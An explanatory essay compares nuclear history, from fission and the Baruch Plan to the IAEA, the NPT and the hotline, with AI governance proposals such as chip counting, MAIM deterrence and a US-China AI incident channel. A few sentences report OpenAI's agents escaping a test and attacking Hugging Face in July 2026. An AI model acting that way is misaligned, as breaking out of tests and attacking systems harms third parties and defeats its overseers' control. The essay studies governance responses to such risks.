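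Even the atomic bomb looks unremarkable when measured by explosive yield per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that making one more bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with roughly $10,500 for a ton of TNT. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that the bomb's significance lies in how much energy physics allows in so little material, not in yield per dollar. For a government in 1945, energy per kilogram was the more important measure, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

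### From fission to Hiroshima

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and he published almost immediately. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes what followed as a struggle over what physicists should publish. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had already thought in 1933 of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. He saw that it might be used to make a weapon, so he told few people and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret.

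Once Hahn's result was public, other physicists were likely to think of a chain reaction, as Szilard had. He meant to ask the two most likely to do so, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to keep quiet, but a cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 its second article showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a project in the war office.

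Szilard had more success in the United States, where he stopped Fermi from publishing a finding that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard's secrecy may have made little difference, because Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Hatz reports that a separate study by Grace found Szilard's success to be limited or ambiguous at best. His efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of the possible consequences of their work.

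Szilard also wanted the American government to act, so he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The committee Roosevelt set up did little for three years. When British scientists sent the committee their latest results on the bomb, its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then made the case in Washington.

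The Manhattan Project began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. In three years it spent more than a hundred times as much as the government had spent on the work in the previous three. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans. The project cost $1.83 billion, equal to nine days of American war spending. All five major powers in the war tried to develop a bomb, but only the United States committed resources on this scale before the war ended.

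The first working atomic weapon came six and a half years after the discovery of fission. The bomb was sudden mainly for people outside the programme, who learned of it when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Those inside had years to think about the consequences, but they were working in a hurry because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. German officials had in fact decided in 1942 not to attempt a programme on that scale. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies did so little spying on the German project, since fear of it was a main reason for their own.

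### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet spies had much more success. Fortune (2023) describes them as committed communists who also thought the bomb was too powerful for one country to hold, and who could tell themselves they were only helping an ally. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain.

As Ord tells it, spies' reports were especially useful to the Soviets for correcting mistakes. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors that mixed uranium evenly with graphite or heavy water, and had calculated that these would need enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. They rethought the layout and almost at once found one that worked. They also first learned from spies that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb.

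It is hard to say how much time this saved. Uranium was scarce in the Soviet Union, and the head of the Soviet project thought ore captured in Germany had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. The Americans also revealed a good deal themselves in the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had made the bomb. They published it in August 1945, partly to draw a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. An early printing mentioned an unexpected fault in the reactors. Groves had the sentence removed from the next edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two saw at once that it was important. Ord thinks the report otherwise told the Soviets little new, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, consider it especially helpful to them and note that the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian.

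After Hiroshima, no censor could hide the most valuable fact about the atomic bomb, that it could be built. Governments no longer risked spending a fortune on something that might not work, and Stalin immediately expanded the Soviet programme.

American officials badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty, and President Truman believed him. Groves was relying on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and the secrecy meant that few people could point out that low-grade ore would also work. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Earlier that year, according to Carl Robichaud in the magazine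 Asterisk, American intelligence had given 1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely.

### The plan to put uranium under international ownership

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin negotiations on controlling it, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He left the meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt mainly saw him as a possible security risk.

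After Hiroshima, the idea of international control of atomic energy became respectable. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it the following month. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, then led a committee to work out an American position. Consultants under Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which was ready in March 1946.

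The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail. Bomb-makers and power companies need much the same material, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what the owners intended to do with it. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run all the world's uranium mines, refineries and nuclear fuel plants. A country that mined its own uranium would then be in breach, whatever its reasons. States could still operate power stations and do peaceful research, under licence and inspection. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single state would inherit them all if the scheme collapsed.

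The plan had weak points. It relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding other isotopes to make it useless for weapons, but scientists soon objected that this would not work reliably. It also left open, probably on purpose, what would happen to existing American bombs, since some supporters wanted to destroy them and others wanted the United Nations to have them.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal five days later.

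| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | International ownership | Private industry, under licence and inspection | National ownership |
| First steps | Gradual exchange of information | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at the end, with their fate left open | Given up at the end | Destruction within three months |
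| Violations | Plants spread among countries as insurance | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Penalties under each state's own law, with the veto kept |

Baruch's changes made a difficult proposal worse for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both at the start. If the United States then abandoned the plan, it would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet mines and laboratories were. Soviet officials also expected Americans to dominate any international authority. Hatz reports that one study concluded they saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

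Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto issue. Acheson and others thought it was irrelevant because if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, regardless of any Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, so he had little room to compromise. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions amounted to a refusal. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

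Some Americans and Britons preferred force. Several generals argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had often campaigned for peace, wanted the United States to threaten war. Truman did not try it. The public was tired of fighting, planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were, and the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Secrecy was so tight that one war plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven.

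### Could the two sides have agreed?

Zaidi and Dafoe describe a short period when officials took seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive. The Second World War had just discredited ordinary diplomacy, and governments were already creating new international bodies. The public expected any future war to destroy whole cities. The scientists who had built the bomb had enormous prestige and campaigned for international control. Some hard-headed officials also supported it, either because it was popular or because they expected to blame Moscow when it failed.

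This support disappeared quickly. In February and March 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe. The diplomat George Kennan sent a long telegram from Moscow arguing against cooperation. Acheson's committee finished its report during these months. By mid-1946, when Baruch was presenting his plan, the administration had largely given up hope of an agreement, and both it and the Soviets were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

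Other accounts make a missed chance seem less likely. Robichaud writes that the American proposal had little prospect of success during the Cold War because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe come close to this view. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The hardest obstacle was inspection, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. They think success would have required a very different history, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and his successors accepting a junior position.

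The two views conflict less than they seem to. Influential people in Washington were willing for some months to discuss giving up the American monopoly, but there is little sign that Stalin would have accepted any version of the offer. The evidence about Stalin is thinner, and Gromyko was remembering events from long before, but his account fits Stalin's full commitment to a Soviet bomb from August 1945. Nobody tried Bohr's suggestion of talking to Stalin earlier. Doing so would have given away less than Roosevelt supposed, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. It might also have kept Stalin from suspecting that his allies were hiding a weapon from him, but whether that would have changed his mind is a guess.

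### The institutions that did follow

| Capability | Institution | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, July 1945 | UN Atomic Energy Commission, January 1946 | 6 months |
| First atomic test, July 1945 | US Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 1 year |
| First atomic test, July 1945 | International Atomic Energy Agency, July 1957 | 12 years |
| First intercontinental missile test, August 1957 | Washington–Moscow hotline, June 1963 | Nearly 6 years |
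| First hydrogen bomb test, November 1952 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Nearly 11 years |
| First atomic test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years |

The United States settled domestic control of atomic energy first. A bill introduced in October 1945 would have given the armed forces a large role, and most of the younger atomic scientists campaigned against it. The act that Truman signed in August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. Scientists who spent the first half of 1946 lobbying Congress had less time to examine the plans for international control. The act also barred the government from sharing weapons information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952.

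By then it was too late to prevent an arms race. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan called Atoms for Peace. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes, and an international agency would oversee the nuclear material.

That agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first bombs, sees the Baruch Plan as a forerunner of modern nuclear safeguards, but the IAEA had far fewer powers than Oppenheimer's group had wanted. It owned no mines or fuel plants. Under the basic agreements, its inspectors checked the materials and sites that a government had declared, and could impose only conditions the government had accepted. Atoms for Peace also partly undermined its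 own purpose, since the trade in civilian equipment gave more countries the means to make bombs.

The agreements of 1963 followed the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Grace estimates that intercontinental missiles had cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, let leaders communicate at closer to that speed.

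The test ban was also a response to public alarm about radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to distinguish those tests from earthquakes. A similar disagreement had defeated the plans of 1946. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to let in inspectors.

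### Why did so few states build the bomb?

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He drew on a secret study that named eight likely newcomers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had built a bomb by then. India and South Africa did so later, and the other four never did. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

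The forecasters had assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. But only four countries had built the bomb by then, including France, which first tested one that February. This was a small sample, and the first three had started during or just after the Second World War.

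The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 formalized the decision not to build nuclear weapons. Five states had tested them by then, and those that signed promised not to pass on weapons technology. The other signatories promised to accept IAEA safeguards and not to acquire weapons. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. Hatz reports the argument that the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small.

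The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out. Robichaud compares the treaty in these years to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and attributes much of the restraint to other causes. The United States promised to protect its allies on the condition that they did not acquire their own bombs, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Nuclear exporters tightened their controls only after India exploded a device in 1974. Robichaud thinks the most important factor may have been a growing belief, which the treaty helped to spread, that respectable states do not acquire nuclear weapons.

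The treaty's effect is hard to measure because the governments most willing to sign it often had the least use for a bomb. Sweden, Canada and Australia all considered building one in the 1950s, before the treaty existed, and decided against it. The treaty also did not restrain the states that already had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended.

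## How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

American officials who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually want the country to move faster. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to race for advanced AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department wrote on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet, *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

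The heads of AI companies more often use nuclear history to ask for controls. Sam Altman has cited the IAEA and also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power stations (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). Dario Amodei has gone further, arguing that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material rather than aeroplanes and cars, according to Daalder's summary in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*. Governments let companies sell aeroplanes that pass inspection, but they restrict who may hold plutonium, so Amodei's comparison implies much stricter rules.

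A Manhattan Project and an IAEA are close to opposite policies. Someone who accepts that AI is like nuclear weapons still has to decide which part of nuclear history to copy.

The call for a new Manhattan Project also leaves out that Germany's bomb effort was far smaller than Manhattan Project scientists feared. A government that sped up AI for fear of China would need good intelligence about what China was building. The US government began the bomb programme and ran it throughout, which is why a commentary in Mint calls the bomb and AI "polar opposites". Private companies already lead in AI, so a government that wanted its own programme would have to pay them, take them over or start behind them.

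### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation". She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, and found more in their reference lists. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing treaties to military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

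| Problem area | Nuclear experience | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Do not put off safety research until powerful AI is close, because secrets leak and rivals will be right behind |
| International security | Arms races and deterrence | Competition is especially dangerous when the rivals are closely matched |
| International institutions | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Limit things that an inspector can check |
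| Domestic safety rules | Regulation of nuclear power | Make developers show that a risk is below an agreed level |

Her selection favours the analogy because it would have excluded an author who considered it and dismissed it in two pages. The review therefore shows what researchers can learn from nuclear history, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or computer security.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can supply concepts, warnings and bolder options even though the two are not much alike. For example, researchers combined the theory of nuclear arms races with the theory of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Boudreaux and colleagues treat the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Hatz adds that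 differences can also be instructive, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This argument is persuasive for concepts and options, which can be useful even if history doesn't repeat itself. It is less persuasive for warnings. The Baruch Plan's failure is a reason to expect a similar AI plan to fail only if today's governments would object on the same grounds as Stalin's, and that has to be shown. Anyone who says that an AI agency would work because the IAEA has must also show that the two cases are similar in the ways that matter.

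Hatz also noticed that early studies focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones draw on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She suggests the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can publish.

### Which differences weaken which policies?

The most obvious difference is that AI is mostly built by private companies. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. A state that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly making a promise about weapons that only a government was likely to build. An AI treaty would require a state to make promises on behalf of companies, some of which might prefer to move abroad. This weakens any plan that assumes governments need only agree among themselves. But a government can change the law on ownership, as Congress did when it gave a civilian commission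 control of atomic energy in 1946. A treaty can also make states answer for their companies, and Klyman and Piliero point out that the Outer Space Treaty already does.

Gibbons compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide almost alone to release a model that others might misuse. But the president is elected, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors. This difference strengthens the case for regulation, and Gibbons concludes that oversight has to cover every company because goodwill is not enough.

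Breadth of use is harder to change. Nuclear power and weapons programmes do overlap. Civilian companies also enrich uranium, though to a lower level, and Oppenheimer's group rejected inspection in 1946 because the two kinds of programme had so much in common. Klyman and Piliero therefore overstate the difference when they say inspectors can tell them apart because enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium have no peaceful purpose. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is, while no measurement can show whether an AI model will be used peacefully. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

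This difference mainly weakens the bargain behind Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries gave up military uses of nuclear technology in return for help with civilian ones. It also means that a country would lose a great deal by banning AI outright, because AI is useful in nearly every industry. A country can do without nuclear power, which supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or bank loans, avoid this problem because regulators already supervise those fields.

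The same article adds that a bomb's value is nearly all-or-nothing. Even one old bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas an old AI model gives its owner very little. There is no moment at which a country "has" AI, so it is hard to say what an AI non-proliferation treaty would forbid. The article allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create such a moment if the first country to build it gained a lasting lead.

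Many of the works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no Hiroshima, and that governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. This is a serious problem for proposals that require governments to give up a lot, such as an international body with a monopoly on advanced AI. But even a shock may not be enough to get such proposals adopted. The Baruch Plan failed less than eighteen months after Hiroshima. For a modest agreement, a near miss may be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon went off.

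AI may never cause a single shock comparable to Hiroshima. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger more to nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failures that could follow a nuclear war, than to the explosions. If AI does harm through a series of indirect effects, governments that wait for such a shock before acting will act too late.

The last difference is that AI companies sell their product to the public. The US military keeps its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", a standard it calls surety. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, argues that a business that depends on rapid distribution cannot meet this standard, and cites the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July as evidence. This difference weakens any policy that relies on locking models away. However, a company that sells access to a model on its own computers can still withdraw that access. Once a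 company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further. Rules about release therefore have to apply before the weights are published.

### Can governments count chips as they count uranium?

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually give the agency several jobs, including setting standards, doing research and inspecting. Inspection depends most on the nuclear comparison. If a country has diverted some of its declared nuclear material to a bomb programme, IAEA inspectors should find the total short. This check cannot work for software, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

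The main reply is that inspectors could count chips. Developers need very large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, and a few companies dominate their supply. Nvidia dominates design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacture, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Baker, who thinks counting chips could make an AI treaty no harder to check than what nuclear inspectors have handled before. People would have to develop the technical methods and institutions in advance.

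Several proposals build on the idea. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and together restrict supplies to states that stay out. The Google DeepMind researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed that only states with adequate domestic regulation should have powerful chips. Both plans would probably face the complaint that non-nuclear states have made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a club of advanced countries is holding back the rest.

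AI Frontiers' article argues that chips are not a good substitute for uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and the controls give Chinese firms a reason to develop their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip. This last objection is probably the most serious, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, which does not change. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of AI work each unit of computing can do has been growing tenfold annually. At that rate, a country limited by treaty to 10,000 chips could within two years do what now takes a million.

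Even supporters of controls on computing accept that the nuclear comparison has limits. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that published model weights have no nuclear parallel, since a country that downloads a finished model doesn't have to train one.

So the comparison supports a narrower policy than its advocates sometimes suggest. Counting chips could reveal who can train the next leading model, perhaps for some years, but it would not contain models already public. AI Frontiers' article comes close to this view when it says that export controls provide a window of time and that the question is how to use it. Uranium controls also provided less time than their designers expected, as General Groves's attempt to corner the supply showed.

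An AI treaty would probably need more inspections than the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing in early 1963 for a complete ban on nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins at that point, when the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered no more than three. Their dispute was about telling explosions from earthquakes, which instruments could mostly do from a distance. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a weather model or a system for attacking computer networks, so inspectors who have counted its chips still need permission to look inside.

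### The dispute in autumn 2026

The break-ins by AI agents that summer made the comparison more popular and led several specialists in nuclear policy to object to it. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs that Minval published in Russian translation, argues that AI will be harder to govern, for the reasons above, and that the nuclear record is worse than people who want to copy it believe.

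According to the essay, pressure from the superpowers often did more than international institutions to stop countries from building bombs. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programmes when the United States offered protection and trade and threatened to cut off military support. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland stopped mainly because of the cost, while Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb enough to withstand pressure and got it. The essay also credits luck for the absence of nuclear war, since a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis.

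This second criticism is more damaging to the case for an AI agency because it weakens the IAEA as a precedent. If American security guarantees did much to prevent proliferation, an AI agency would need to offer something equally valuable, and no proposal yet identifies what a government would accept in exchange for staying behind in AI.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, defends the comparison on different grounds. He points out that governments do not let private companies own nuclear weapons, and asks why they let companies own a technology that its builders consider comparably dangerous. His argument depends only on the stakes being similar, so most of the technical differences do not affect it. Daalder accepts one difference, that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling, and treats it as a reason to hurry.

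His remedies are weaker. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish, but this would leave the company's competitors in private hands. He also misreads the Baruch Plan when he says it failed because it asked the only nuclear power to give up its advantage. The United States proposed the plan, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, rejected it. For AI, this suggests that the country in second place may be harder to persuade.

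Critics of the comparison mostly propose rules for behaviour instead of limits on the technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from having the means to do so. Klyman and Piliero would like a similar pledge on using AI in influence operations. They also recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model. It required American and Soviet ships to warn each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and governments could adapt it to give notice of AI accidents or large training runs. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly advises strategists to study how states have tried to control information technologies. But these pledges are easier to make because they are harder to enforce, and a government's pledge about its own conduct does not cover an AI agent that attacks a company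 without instructions.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists borrow from nuclear deterrence instead of nuclear inspection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hatz reviews, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that a state seeking dominance through superintelligence could expect its rivals to attack its computing infrastructure. If every major power knows that its own project is vulnerable to such attacks, none has much reason to make the attempt.

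The name refers to mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Under that doctrine, each side can retaliate with devastating force because enough of its nuclear weapons can survive the other's first strike (Foundation for American Innovation, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026). Neither side attacks because it would be destroyed in return.

The two threats differ in how much they cost the state that ignores them. Let V be what a state would gain if it succeeded, C what it would lose if its rival's response succeeded, and q the probability of that response succeeding. Going ahead is worthwhile if

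(1 − q) × V > q × C

so the threat deters only when q is greater than V ÷ (V + C). Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100. Under MAD the state could lose most of its cities, so C might be 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If sabotage would cost only the project, C might be 10, and the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 91 per cent.

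MAIM's threat is easier to believe, as its supporters could argue, because a leader is more likely to order sabotage than to order the deaths of millions. But the attacked state might retaliate. If the sabotage could lead to nuclear war, C is very large and MAIM may deter, but mainly through the old threat of nuclear war.

Vulnerability also plays a different part in MAD and MAIM. Under MAD, both sides are safer when each can protect its weapons, for instance on submarines, because neither then has to fire first for fear of losing them. MAIM works only while AI projects remain exposed, but a state has good reason to put its data centres underground or store a copy of its model elsewhere, which weakens the deterrent. Hatz cites Baum and colleagues, who draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory. They suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks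 on its essential AI infrastructure, which are the attacks that MAIM depends on.

Finally, a missile launch is visible, whereas a rival would have to guess how close an AI project was to superintelligence. An attack that came too late would be useless, so the rival would be tempted to strike early. This is closer to a preventive attack, such as Israel's on Iraq, than to the Cold War stand-off. Large data centres are easier to find than Soviet nuclear facilities were in the 1940s, but it is no easier to find out what they are computing.

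In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth doubts that AI competition can become as stable as the Cold War eventually did. He contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the game of chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the worst result comes if neither swerves. Kluth thinks AI is closer to chicken and finds this more frightening, since a crash could happen by accident. Yet chicken also gives a driver a selfish reason to swerve when the other will not. If a crash would mean extinction, a country should slow down even if its rival keeps going, which is the opposite of what most people who speak of an AI race conclude.

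### The hotline and the AI-incident channel

The United States and China made one small agreement about AI and nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launch decisions, according to Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Express Tribune reports that China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

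The channel's closest nuclear parallel is the hotline of 1963. Both are cheap and need no inspectors, and two governments can use either while continuing to compete. The hotline also suggests that such a link can matter long before a larger treaty exists. Washington and Moscow agreed on it five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, when each wanted to know what the other's forces were doing.

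They could explain those movements because they commanded the forces. A government may know very little about an AI incident that begins inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company did not identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, American officials would have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing for a week, and Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency.

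A second agreement between the superpowers, made in 1971, is therefore a better model for what the channel has to do. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. An AI version would need to define which incidents count, and each government would need a law requiring companies to report them quickly. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. The channel is a good example, because Washington can pass on only what American companies have told it.

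## How have states responded when a rival suddenly gained an advantage?

American politicians who describe AI as a race with China usually assume that a country loses power when a rival gets ahead in technology, and that it can recover if it acts quickly. Both have happened. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to small Spanish forces within a few years. Japan reformed so thoroughly after American steamships arrived in 1853 that it defeated Russia half a century later. But governments have also spent heavily to close gaps that did not exist.

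### Japan and China after the steamships

For more than two centuries the shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade, and had confined that trade to Nagasaki. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy anchored near Edo (now Tokyo) with four warships, two of them steamers, and delivered a letter from the American president asking for trade. He returned the following February with a larger squadron, and the shogun's officials agreed to open two ports. In 1858 they signed treaties that fixed Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts.

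The shogunate began to build a modern navy, but it had lost authority by giving in to the foreigners. Its strongest opponents, in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū, wanted to drive them out, until Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863 and 1864. Samurai from the two domains overthrew the shogunate in 1868 in the name of the young Emperor Meiji, and then copied far more from the West than the shogunate had.

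Japan's new government replaced the domains with prefectures in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and stopped paying the samurai their hereditary stipends in 1876. Many of its leaders toured the United States and Europe between 1871 and 1873 to see what was worth copying. The government adopted different institutions from different countries.

| Japanese institution | Main foreign model |
|---|---|
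| Navy | Britain |
| Army | France, then Germany from the 1880s |
| School system, 1872 | France |
| Engineering college, 1873 | Britain, with a Scottish engineer as its first head |
| Central bank, 1882 | Belgium |
| Constitution, 1889 | Prussia |

Former samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, and Japan's new conscript army defeated them. Japan beat China in 1894–95, regained legal authority over foreigners on its soil in 1899 and beat Russia in 1905. Though it had escaped foreign rule itself, it took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. The recovery took about fifty years, though people now remember it as fast.

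Britain defeated China's Qing empire in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. After these defeats, Qing officials began a programme they called self-strengthening, building arsenals and shipyards and buying foreign warships. By 1894 China's northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than any ship in the Japanese navy. Japan sank or captured most of that fleet within six months.

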